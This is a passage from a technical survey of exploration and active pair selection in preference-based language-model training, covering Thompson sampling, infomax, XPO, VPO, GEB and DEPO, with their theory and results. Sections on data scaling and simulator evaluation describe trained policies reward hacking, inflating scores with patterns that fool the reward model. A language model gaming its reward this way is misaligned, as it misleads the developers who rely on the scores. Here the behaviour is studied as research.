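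*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A greedy learner would pick the first option and probably never try the others. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best given the results so far, which is 0.82 for the first, 0.18 for the third, and almost zero for the second. A learner that experimented at random would try the second option as often as the third, even though the second is almost certainly not the best.

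Preference labels record only a winner, so there is no success rate to track. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, by Yue, Broder and colleagues, defines a problem with this kind of feedback, in which the learner picks two options in each round and sees which one wins a noisy comparison. The main example is a search engine with several ranking methods. Users can't easily rate the results numerically, but if the engine interleaves two rankings, their clicks show which one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies the assumptions of the paper's analysis.

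*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) combines the two ideas. Its method keeps a distribution over the win probability of every pair. It draws a value for each pair and picks the option that beats the most others in that draw. It then makes a second, independent draw and picks as the opponent the option with the highest drawn probability of beating the first. The method uses confidence bounds to rule out options that are very unlikely to be the overall winner, because otherwise it can spend a long time on an option that easily beats weak rivals but narrowly loses to the best one.

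Both papers judge a method by its regret, which measures how far the options it shows fall short of the best one. A good method therefore ends up comparing the best option with itself, which adds no regret but provides no new information. A developer buying labels cares only about the quality of the final model, and pays no more to show a labeller a terrible response than a good one.

### Telling ignorance from disagreement

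Wu and Liu's method counts the wins for every pair, which is impossible for all the responses a language model could write. The reward model has to estimate the uncertainty instead, but an ordinary one gives only a single score, which doesn't show how uncertain it is. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that predicts whether people will call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. If it gives each answer 50%, people may be evenly split, in which case more labels won't change the prediction. The network may also have had too little data, in which case a single label might be enough to determine the answer.

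An epistemic neural network separates these cases using a randomly drawn extra input, the epistemic index $z$. Each value of $z$ produces one plausible set of predictions, and if the predictions change with $z$, more data could reduce the uncertainty. An ensemble is a simple example, where $z$ is the member's number. Some designs also give each member a prior network, which is randomly initialised and stays fixed during training. The trainable part learns to correct the prior network's output where there are data, but elsewhere the random differences remain, so the members' predictions differ.

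For preference labels, each member predicts the probability that the first response will win. If every member predicts 50%, another label on that pair is unlikely to help. If half the members predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but one comparison would be strong evidence for one group over the other. Pessimistic training subtracts this kind of disagreement from a response's score, whereas active selection uses it to choose which pairs to label. Neither method can detect a mistake that all the members share.

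### Four rules for picking a pair

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compares passive sampling with three active rules. To show how the rules differ, in the invented example below four ensemble members each score the same four answers.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: chlorophyll breaks down | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
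| B: the same in other words | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| C: the tree reclaims nutrients | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| D: frost paints the leaves | 1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

Boltzmann selection uses one score per response and ignores uncertainty. It samples $N$ responses, gives each a probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is its score, and draws two different ones. A lower temperature $\tau$ favours high scores more strongly. With the mean scores and $\tau=0.1$, it picks A and B 95% of the time, although every member gives the same comparison between them.

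Infomax looks for the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. It samples $N$ responses, computes every pair's choice probability under many values of $z$, and picks the pair for which that probability varies most:

$$\arg\max_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{Var}_z\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y\mid z)-r(x,y'\mid z)\big)\big]$$

Here it picks C and D, which have a variance of 0.059, over A and C, which have 0.040. But because D isn't the best answer under any member, much of the information in the label is about an answer that isn't needed.

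Double Thompson sampling looks for two responses that might each be the best. Dwaracherla and colleagues simplified Wu and Liu's version:

1. Sample $N$ responses from the language model.
2. Draw an index $z$ and take the response with the highest score under it.
3. Draw a new index and take its highest-scoring response, repeating until the two responses differ.
4. After a set number of failed attempts, choose the second response at random.

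A has the highest score under three members and C has the highest under the fourth, so this rule almost always compares A with C. C, the unusual answer, therefore has a chance to win as long as some member still ranks it first.

### An early test with a fixed language model

In the 2024 experiments, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 candidates for each prompt. A rule picked two of them, and a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated a human rater choosing between them. The simulated choices were noisy enough that two choices on the same pair would match only 62% of the time on average. Dwaracherla and colleagues updated their own reward model, an ensemble of ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano, after every 32 choices. To measure progress, they used the ensemble to pick the best of 100 new candidates and recorded how strongly the simulated rater preferred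 that response to an ordinary one.

Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many comparisons to match what passive sampling achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well early but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting for information that did not help identify good responses.

One prompt shows how estimating uncertainty can help. The simulated rater preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time, but Boltzmann selection came to favour the other and never corrected the error. Double Thompson sampling also favoured the wrong response at times, but its range of uncertainty still included the right answer, and after 40,000 comparisons its estimate favoured the right response.

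The language model did not change during these experiments, so its range of answers could not narrow. But an answer it gives once in a thousand samples would appear in only about 10% of candidate sets. Making the model give such answers more often requires changing its training, for example by adding a bonus to the loss.

### Learning while the labels arrive

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained the language model as well. They started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been fine-tuned on examples but not trained on preferences. They used 200,000 distinct training prompts in batches of 64, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulated the labellers. The table shows the four algorithms they compared.

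| Algorithm | Source of the compared responses | When the models learn | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Initial policy | Once, after all labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | Most recently trained policy | Every 400 batches, restarting from the initial models | Random |
| Online | Current policy | After every batch | Random two of sixteen |
| Information-directed | Current policy | After every batch | Infomax over sixteen |

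The online algorithm first updates the reward model on the 64 new labels. It then trains the policy on the labelled pairs and on extra pairs, each made from the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest out of the sixteen. Another 64 prompts provide more of these extra pairs without new labels. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model. The best version of this beat offline training somewhat but fell well short of the online algorithm.

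The information-directed algorithm adds an ensemble of 100 members, each with its own prior network, which enlarges the reward model by less than 5%. Two of the paper's examples come from the start of training, before the ensemble has any labels. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the variance was lowest for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and highest for "positive" and "Neutral." For a reading question, it was lowest for two responses that made the same statement and highest for two that supported the same conclusion with different reasoning. In these cases infomax selected pairs that differed in substance, which a rule based on rare words could miss.

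### The late drop and the affirmative nudge

Earlier online methods improve for a number of batches and then get much worse. A developer can go back to an older version of the policy or lower the learning rate, but Asghari and colleagues found that both remedies gave worse results than their own. They add a small positive constant $\epsilon$, the affirmative nudge, to the training signal. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the main part of the update is:

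$$\Big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Here $p$ is the reward model's probability that $y$ wins, and $\nabla\log\pi$ is the change in parameters that makes $y$ more likely. Each pair enters the update in both orders. If the reward model gives the better response a 70% chance of winning, the two signals without the nudge are +0.2 and −0.2. A nudge of 0.05, for example, changes them to +0.25 and −0.15, so the update pushes the policy toward the better response more strongly than it pushes it away from the worse one.

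Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents the drop but don't explain why. If the pairs were random draws from the policy's full distribution, a constant would cancel out on average, because the probabilities must sum to 1. But the candidates come from top-5 sampling, which picks each token from the five most likely. The nudge therefore tends to move probability towards text that the policy samples and away from text that the reward model never scores. This might stop probability from moving to unlabelled responses, which can happen in DPO.

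The same mechanism could make the policy's responses less varied. Asghari and colleagues report win rates but not response variety, so we don't know whether this happened. The KL penalty offers limited protection because it ties the policy to a moving average of its own recent parameters. This limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves from the initial model.

### A measured tenfold gain and an extrapolated thousandfold one

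With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This measured tenfold gain in data efficiency is due to the whole method, which includes online updates and the nudge as well as the choice of pairs. Information-directed exploration also beat the online algorithm, and that comparison is the fairest test of pair selection.

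The paper's larger figure, a thousandfold gain at a million labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels:

$$w(n)=1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between algorithms. The thousandfold gain depends on extending the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times as many. The gain grows from tenfold to a thousandfold only if $b$ is about twice as large for exploration as for offline training, and remains so far beyond the measured range. The formula also predicts that every win rate will approach 100%, but in the 2024 study the curves levelled off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity.

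Both figures depend on a simulator that both supplied the labels and scored the results. The evaluation can detect a policy that exploits errors in the small reward model, because the simulator would score its responses lower, but not one that exploits the simulator itself, for example by writing confident, well-formatted answers if the simulator overrates them. An algorithm that learns from fewer labels may also need fewer to learn the labeller's weaknesses. The simulator also follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so it suits a reward model built on that assumption better than real people would.

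Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, show why a separate check matters. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO and measured both the judge's win rate and accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. With a weak judge, win rates often passed 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Their active method keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, then labels the pairs with the widest gap in DPO's implicit reward. It did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about twenty times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. With the weak judge, its accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, and by 0.4 points with active selection. The method has no ensemble, though, so the result is only weak evidence about infomax or double Thompson sampling.

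### Informative labels can make poor training pairs

A more direct comparison is less encouraging for both rules. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open-weight models answer each prompt, used an ensemble to choose one pair of answers, and had a language model judge the pair. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs with DPO, and separately trained a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the base model in each case, on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column averages four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat.

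| Rule | Model trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as meaningful. By that standard, infomax and double Thompson sampling both did worse than random pairs for DPO. They introduced the bottom two rules, double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB. Double reverse Thompson sampling pairs the best response under one draw with the worst under another. In the leaf example, it would most often compare A with D. DeltaUCB picks the pair whose gap in quality could be largest given the uncertainty.

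DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. Double Thompson sampling finds two strong answers, but the label then teaches the policy to prefer one good answer to another, often on weak evidence. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm instead labels uncertain pairs to improve a reward model, which then supplies pairs with wide reward gaps for training the policy. Infomax can therefore help in that algorithm and still do badly with DPO. In the table, it was no worse than random pairs for training a reward model. Random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better with the IPO and SimPO losses than with DPO, though only on large datasets.

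*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most informative pairs to label, the opposite of Melikidze and colleagues' view. There is a good argument for this when the goal is to estimate rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information a label carries about the difference between two scores is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. This is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 for a pair that splits 95 to 5. But labeling a near-tie adds little if the reward model already predicts it with confidence, and if the near-tie reflects a difference in taste, more labels won't produce a winner.

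Choosing pairs with wide gaps can also exclude good but unusual answers, which is the problem DivPO was designed to solve. These benchmarks don't measure that effect. Double reverse Thompson sampling reduces the problem because a random draw sometimes ranks an uncertain answer first.

### Choosing the prompts

The choice of prompts also affects how much reward hacking a policy learns. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added five million new prompts to the original one million, but the trained model did not improve. Its test scores peaked at around 3,500 steps and then declined.

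The reward model compared each response with a reference answer and gave it a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning equal quality. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. Hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

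They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for differences between subjects, and added them to the original million. They call this Pre-PPO, after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. It raised the overall score of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1 on their harder test set. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results on a smaller model. The main experiments don't include a random 10% of the new prompts as a control, so some of the benefit may come from adding fewer prompts and not from choosing the right ones.

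Shen and colleagues also trained on code and mathematics first, because those rewards are harder to hack. Scores rose throughout training on tasks checked by a program, until about step 2,800 on tasks where the reward model had a correct answer for reference, and until about step 2,100 where the reference was only the best of several responses from the earlier model. With both changes, human evaluators' overall score for the large model rose from 64.4 to 67.6. That increase is better evidence than a higher learned reward, because the evaluators did not provide the training signal.

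Entropy, a measure of variety in the model's responses, fell steadily in ordinary training. With the new method, it stayed higher for creative writing and role play but was lower for mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. Shen and colleagues argue that creative prompts with large, obvious differences between responses make a model lose variety quickly, and that Pre-PPO removes many of these prompts. A simpler explanation is that the policy trained less on creative prompts and so had less opportunity to lose variety on them.

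## Adding exploration bonuses to preference training

Rules for choosing pairs cannot help the model learn good answers that it almost never writes. An exploration bonus acts earlier, changing the training objective so that the model produces more responses that the labels provide little information about.

### Optimism and upper confidence bounds

Most bonuses are based on optimism in the face of uncertainty, a principle from general reinforcement learning. The learner treats each option as if it were as good as the data allow. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) give the usual justification in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. If the optimistic view is right, the learner receives a high reward, and if it is wrong, the result improves the learner's estimates.

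In a bandit problem, the learner can apply this principle with an upper confidence bound. It gives each arm an index and pulls the arm with the highest one:

$$\text{index}=\bar r+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n}}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the arm's average payout, $n$ is the number of times the learner has pulled it, and $t$ is the total number of pulls so far. In the earlier example with two slot machine arms, a greedy learner abandoned the better arm forever after one unlucky trial. With this index, the neglected arm's bonus grows while the other arm's shrinks, so the learner returns to the better arm by the seventh pull at the latest, even if the other arm has paid out every time.

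Count-based bonuses apply the same idea to larger problems by adding a reward of roughly $1/\sqrt n$ for a situation the learner has encountered $n$ times. Counting fails for text because almost every response longer than a few words is new and would receive the same bonus. A method for language models needs another way to measure how much information the data provide about a response.

Unlike the pessimism used in offline training, optimism raises the score of an uncertain response so that somebody will check it. It therefore makes sense only if new labels follow. (Thompson sampling draws a plausible value at random instead of taking the highest.)

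### When sampling from the policy fails

In each round of online DPO, the current policy generates two responses, a labeller compares them, and DPO fits a new policy to all the pairs collected so far. The method has no exploration bonus, so any exploration comes from random sampling, which Xie and colleagues call passive exploration.

They prove that this can fail badly even with a single prompt and two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below $\log(2)/8$, or about 0.087, there is a reference model for which, with at least some fixed probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the best penalised objective by at least 1/8. At $\beta=0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds.

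DPO can fail to learn a better response because the reference model rarely produces it. Let $\beta=0.01$, and suppose the better response has a true reward 0.25 points higher than the ordinary one, so that labellers prefer it 56% of the time. The reference model writes it once in 268,000 samples. The optimal policy would almost always write it, because the factor $e^{0.25/0.01}$ far outweighs its low probability under the reference model. That policy would score 0.125 points above the reference model after subtracting the KL penalty. But training starts from the reference model, so nearly every pair contains the ordinary response twice. DPO's loss on such a pair is the same for every policy, so these pairs don't change the model. After 134,000 rounds of one pair each, there is a 37% chance that the better response has never appeared.

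The number of rounds falls steeply as $\beta$ rises, from 259 at $\beta=0.02$ to 32 at $\beta=0.03$. The theorem also does not account for generalisation, whereas a real model that learns from one good answer will often write more answers like it. Still, it shows that fresh samples from the policy do not fix poor coverage. Song and colleagues' argument for online sampling, described earlier, assumed that the reference model already covered the good responses.

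### XPO, line by line

Xie and colleagues' remedy, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), changes one line of DPO's loss and one line of the sampling. It starts with the reference model as the policy and no data, then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt $x$. Sample one response $y$ from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference model.
2. Ask a labeller which is better.
3. Add the labelled pair to the dataset.
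4. Fit the next policy to the whole dataset by minimising the loss below.

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_i\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{c,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{c,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{r,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{r,i}\mid x_i)}\right)$$

At the end, XPO returns the best of the policies it has produced, judged on validation data.

The first sum is the exploration bonus, whose strength is set by $\alpha$, and the second is the ordinary DPO loss. Minimising the first sum lowers the probability of responses that came from the reference model, whether or not they were preferred.

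It isn't obvious that this is optimism. The connection comes from the formula for the optimal policy, which can be rearranged to give

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tilde y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y)}=r(\tilde y)-V$$

where $V=\beta\log Z$ is the highest value the penalised objective can reach. For a given reward $r(\tilde y)$, a lower probability for $\tilde y$ means a higher $V$, so the policy matches a reward function under which something much better than $\tilde y$ exists. The DPO term keeps this optimism within the limits of the labels.

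In the two-response example, XPO produces the better response in the second round. The first pair contains the ordinary response twice, so the DPO term has no effect and the bonus lowers that response's probability. The lost probability goes to the better response, which is the only alternative. With real text, it could go to a better answer or to nonsense, and the bonus does not distinguish between them. DPO's tendency to move probability to responses outside the pairs was a hazard in offline training, but XPO is designed to use it, and relies on the next round's labels to correct the policy when the probability moves to bad responses.

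The second change, sampling $\tilde y$ from the reference model, also matters. According to Xie and colleagues, drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the algorithm from exploring when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference model has good coverage. Their guarantee also holds if the second response comes from another fixed source or from a randomly chosen past policy.

After $T$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor, XPO's shortfall from the best penalised objective is at most

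$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|\,T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}}$$

The guarantee assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that true rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that the optimal policy is among the $|\Pi|$ policies the network can represent. It also assumes that no policy's log-probability for a response differs from the reference model's by more than $V_{\max}/\beta$.

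XPO's guarantee is useful because it depends on the coverability coefficient, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$, and so has no factor that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$. This coefficient measures coverage by the best possible data source, whereas ordinary coverage uses the reference model as the source. In the two-response example, ordinary coverage is about 268,000, but a source that produced each response half the time would cover every policy with a coefficient of 2.

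It has a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. If labellers prefer the best response to the worst 99% of the time, $R_{\max}$ is at least 4.6, so $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is at least about 9,800. Because the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of $T$, a factor of 9,800 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 96 million. Xie and colleagues regarded this dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

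In a small experiment, Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three large batches, with a preference model as the labeller, and compared XPO with the same procedure without the bonus. XPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 29.4%, against 27.3% without the bonus, and its score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, was 27.2 against 24.9. On grade-school mathematics, the model scored 76.0% with XPO and 72.9% without the bonus, which was slightly below its score before training. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating a run with a different random seed can change the chat win rates by three or four points, more than XPO's gains on those benchmarks.

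*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds similar bonuses to training that limits an unwanted property, such as harmfulness. Its guarantees don't depend on coverage from existing data, and one version of the method doesn't use the Bradley-Terry assumption.

### Comparisons that teach too little

Two similar methods, VPO and SELM, appeared at about the same time as XPO. VPO fits a reward model to the labels and adds a bonus for reward functions with a high best achievable value. Adding a constant to every score would raise that value without changing any prediction, so VPO measures it relative to the average score of a fixed calibration policy. Substituting the formula for the optimal policy turns this bonus into a term that lowers the probability of the calibration policy's responses. If the calibration policy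 is the reference model, this term is the same as XPO's.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, argue that these methods choose the wrong comparisons. They give two examples, each with one prompt and three answers.

In the counterexample to VPO, answer A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have 0. The reference model writes all three equally often, and the calibration policy writes A more than half the time. VPO draws both responses from the current policy, so the first pair omits A with probability 4/9. In that case, the bonus lowers A's probability because the calibration policy mostly writes A, and no preference label offsets this. If the learner allows for rewards up to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, A's probability falls below 1/22,000. From then on, VPO keeps comparing B with C, when it needs to compare each of them with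 A.

Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, VPO stays at least half a point below the optimum for $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the learner allows for. With the numbers above, that is about 11,000 rounds. Any positive bonus causes the failure, but the example depends on a calibration policy that happens to favour the best answer.

Drawing one response from the calibration policy would solve this problem, and XPO and SELM in effect do this, using the reference model as the calibration policy. Li and Yan's other example shows how this kind of sampling can fail. The reference model nearly always writes answer A, which is worthless. B has the maximum reward, $r_{\max}$, and C is two points worse than B. If $r_{\max}$ is 8, B loses to A once in about 3,000 comparisons and C loses to A once in about 400. Both beat A almost every time,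 so the optimistic fit gives them the same top score and the policy writes them equally often. At $\beta=0.1$, this leaves the policy 0.93 points below the optimum. Comparing B directly with C would be much more useful, since B would win 88% of the time, but nearly every pair includes A.

Here the reference model writes B and C with probability $1/\kappa$ each, and the proven failure lasts for $\min\{\kappa,\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}}\}$ rounds. With $r_{\max}=8$ and a large $\kappa$, that is about 1,490 rounds. The theorem guarantees this failure only with probability at least 1/64, and guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01, because it has to hold for every $\beta$ up to 1.

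Neither example contradicts XPO's guarantee. The failure in the VPO example lasts for a time exponential in $1/\beta$, which XPO's bound would rule out, but the example doesn't apply to XPO, which draws one response in each pair from the reference model, and that model writes A a third of the time. The other example does apply to XPO's sampling, but its failure never lasts longer than $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}}$ rounds. XPO's bound contains $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which is about 8.9 million when the range is 8, so after 1,490 rounds it still allows a shortfall far larger than the whole range of rewards. Li and Yan also remark that the losses of XPO and SELM must grow at least in proportion to $\kappa$, but their theorem supports this only until $\kappa$ reaches $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}}$. The example does show that the exponential factor in XPO's guarantee reflects a real weakness of its sampling, not just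 an artefact of the proof.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, had already traced the weakness to the shape of the logistic function, which is steep near zero and almost flat far from it. If two responses are equally good, an error of 0.0001 in the estimated win probability corresponds to an error of 0.0004 points of reward. If one is eight points better, the same error corresponds to about 0.3 points. Comparing a strong response with a weak one therefore gives little information about how good the strong one is.

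Their method, SE-POPO, keeps the opponent strong by training in stages and drawing the second responses in each stage from the policy produced by the previous one. Its bonus favours policies that might have a high probability of beating that opponent, rather than those that might have a high reward. The number of comparisons it needs grows only polynomially with the reward range, so the exponential factor is avoidable, contrary to what Xie and colleagues thought.

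Li and Yan replace the opponent in every round, pairing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They also use the current policy as the calibration policy for the next update. The bonus makes the new policy favour answers whose advantage over the old policy is uncertain, and comparing the two policies measures that advantage. In the example with $r_{\max}=8$, once successive policies both split their output between B and C, half of the pairs compare B with C directly.

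The total loss over $T$ rounds then grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, multiplied by $\kappa^\beta$ and by polynomial factors. At $\beta=0.1$ the exponent of $T$ is 0.52, close to the usual 0.5, and a $\kappa$ of a million multiplies the loss by only four. However, the polynomial factors include the number of possible answers, which for text is far too large for the bound to be useful. The proof also covers only a single prompt, and Li and Yan ran no experiments on language models. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) uses the same pairing of successive policies and adds an explicit uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward.

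### Bonuses that cancel out

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that rewarding a high best achievable value without a calibration policy has no effect on the trained policy under the standard KL penalty. The reward model can obtain the whole bonus by adding the same constant to every score, which changes neither the fit to the labels nor the policy. VPO's calibration removes this constant.

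This bonus does harm under several other penalties. With a forward KL penalty, for example, it rewards the policy for keeping the reference model's responses probable, which is the reverse of what XPO does. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the bonuses in the working versions of XPO, SELM and VPO differ from this formula and do encourage exploration. Their proof therefore raises a concern about the theory but does not show that the earlier methods fail in practice.

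Their general exploratory bonus (GEB) is a family of terms that includes those working versions. In each, the bonus must rise faster with a response's probability if earlier policies sampled that response less often. In practice, the reference model stands in for the earlier policies. Three new members of the family penalise the probability of the reference model's responses in different ways. The training code applies these penalties only to responses that lost their comparison, so that the winners don't become less likely.

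The condition uses rarity under the reference model as a proxy for uncertainty. A response that the reference model rarely generates therefore still qualifies for the bonus even after a thousand labels have shown that it is bad, although by then the DPO term should outweigh the bonus.

The experiments used two models and three rounds of training. The table gives win rates over the starting model on held-out prompts, all with the standard KL penalty.

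| Method | Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB (three versions) | 79.7% to 81.0% | 74.3% to 75.0% |

The three older bonuses beat plain DPO in only three of their six comparisons. All the GEB versions beat it, by 1.2 to 2.6 points, though again a new random seed might produce differences of this size. On AlpacaEval 2.0, two GEB versions scored 28.3% and 26.1%, above DPO's 25.7%, and one scored lower, at 24.9%. As intended, GEB made the policy sample responses that the reference model gives a lower probability. But the wording hardly became more varied. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 84.2% with DPO and between 84.2% and 84.5% with GEB. This kind of bonus is meant to find better responses, and a policy that has found one may still repeat it,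 so keeping the final answers varied takes a different kind of bonus.

### Confidence bounds built from past comparisons

None of these bonuses depends on which comparisons the labellers have already made. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a policy can therefore drop a promising kind of response after a few unlucky labels, with no signal that there was little evidence against it. Their method, DEPO, comes closest to an upper confidence bound for text.

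DEPO runs each response through the frozen reference model and averages the model's internal activations into a list of 512 numbers. The difference between the lists for two responses, $\psi$, describes the pair. A matrix $V_t$ accumulates the differences from all past comparisons, and the uncertainty about a new pair is

$$b_t=\gamma_t\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1}\psi},\qquad V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s\le t}\psi_s\psi_s^\top$$

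where $\lambda$ is a small constant, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma_t$ sets the scale. This generalises a count. If $\psi$ has length 1 and labellers have compared $n$ pairs that differ in exactly the same way, and no others, the uncertainty is $\gamma_t/\sqrt{\lambda+n}$. Two answers that have never been compared can still have low uncertainty if earlier pairs differed in similar ways. DEPO adds $b_t$ to the estimated reward gap between the two responses, so the bonus favours a policy whose responses might plausibly win.

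Zhang and colleagues compared DEPO with plain DPO, XPO and POPO (the bonus from SE-POPO). All four methods used the same sampling and three rounds of training. The first two columns show results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The last column shows results for a 7-billion-parameter coding model, trained with labels that favoured whichever program passed more tests.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate on held-out prompts | Medium coding problems solved |
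|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1% | 72.5% | 14.5% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% | 15.2% |
| POPO | 40.1% | 73.2% | 15.0% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% | 18.8% |

The reported margins of error in the first two columns are 0.5 to 0.7 points, so DEPO's lead over DPO is clear on AlpacaEval and smaller but visible on the held-out prompts. On hard coding problems, DEPO leads by only one point, 9.7% against DPO's 8.7%.

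The confidence bound's contribution to this is harder to determine. To save time, DEPO's practical objective applies the bonus to stored responses instead of sampling new ones from the policy during updates. For these stored responses, $b_t$ is a fixed number inside a logistic function. At the setting that worked best, the median $b_t$ is about 0.02, which changes the strength of the bonus's push on a response by at most 2%. Zhang and colleagues also report that DEPO's comparisons cover the 512-dimensional feature space more evenly than DPO's, with an effective dimension of 81% of the maximum, against 73% for DPO. But they also report that ten directions account for 59% of the variation in DEPO's comparisons. By their definition, that would make the effective dimension no more than 6% of the maximum, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

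In a separate test in the same paper, pairing two responses from the current policy gave a final average reward of 0.21, while pairing a response from the previous policy with one from the reference model gave −2.63. This agrees with the objection to weak opponents. It also shows that drawing both responses from the policy can work well at ordinary settings (DEPO's default $\beta$ was 0.03), although XPO's theory warns against it when $\beta$ is small.

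### What a capable base model changes

A strong base model already writes good answers to many prompts, which might make a bonus unnecessary. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) separate the number of responses somebody has to score from the number the model has to generate, which most of this work combines. They measure the base model by the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probability for a response to the base model's. This ratio is roughly the number of samples needed to get a very good response by chance.

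Online DPO can need that many scored responses, up to a limit exponential in $1/\beta$. A method like XPO needs far fewer, whatever the base model is like. But Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm must either score at least an eighth of all possible responses or generate about as many as the coverage ratio requires, again up to a limit exponential in $1/\beta$. Their proof uses a case where one good response is hidden among a huge number of others. XPO seemed to avoid this requirement in the two-response example only because the ordinary response had a single alternative. Real text offers so many alternatives that moving away from familiar responses doesn't indicate which one is good.

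They also show that training-time bonuses can be computationally hard to use. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, for a simplified class of models in which only the last layer learns, no method that explores solely by sampling from trained policies of that class can both use few scores and run in polynomial time. This worst-case result covers XPO, whose bonus makes the loss hard to minimise exactly, but approximate minimisation may be good enough in practice.

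Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses the base model to do the searching:

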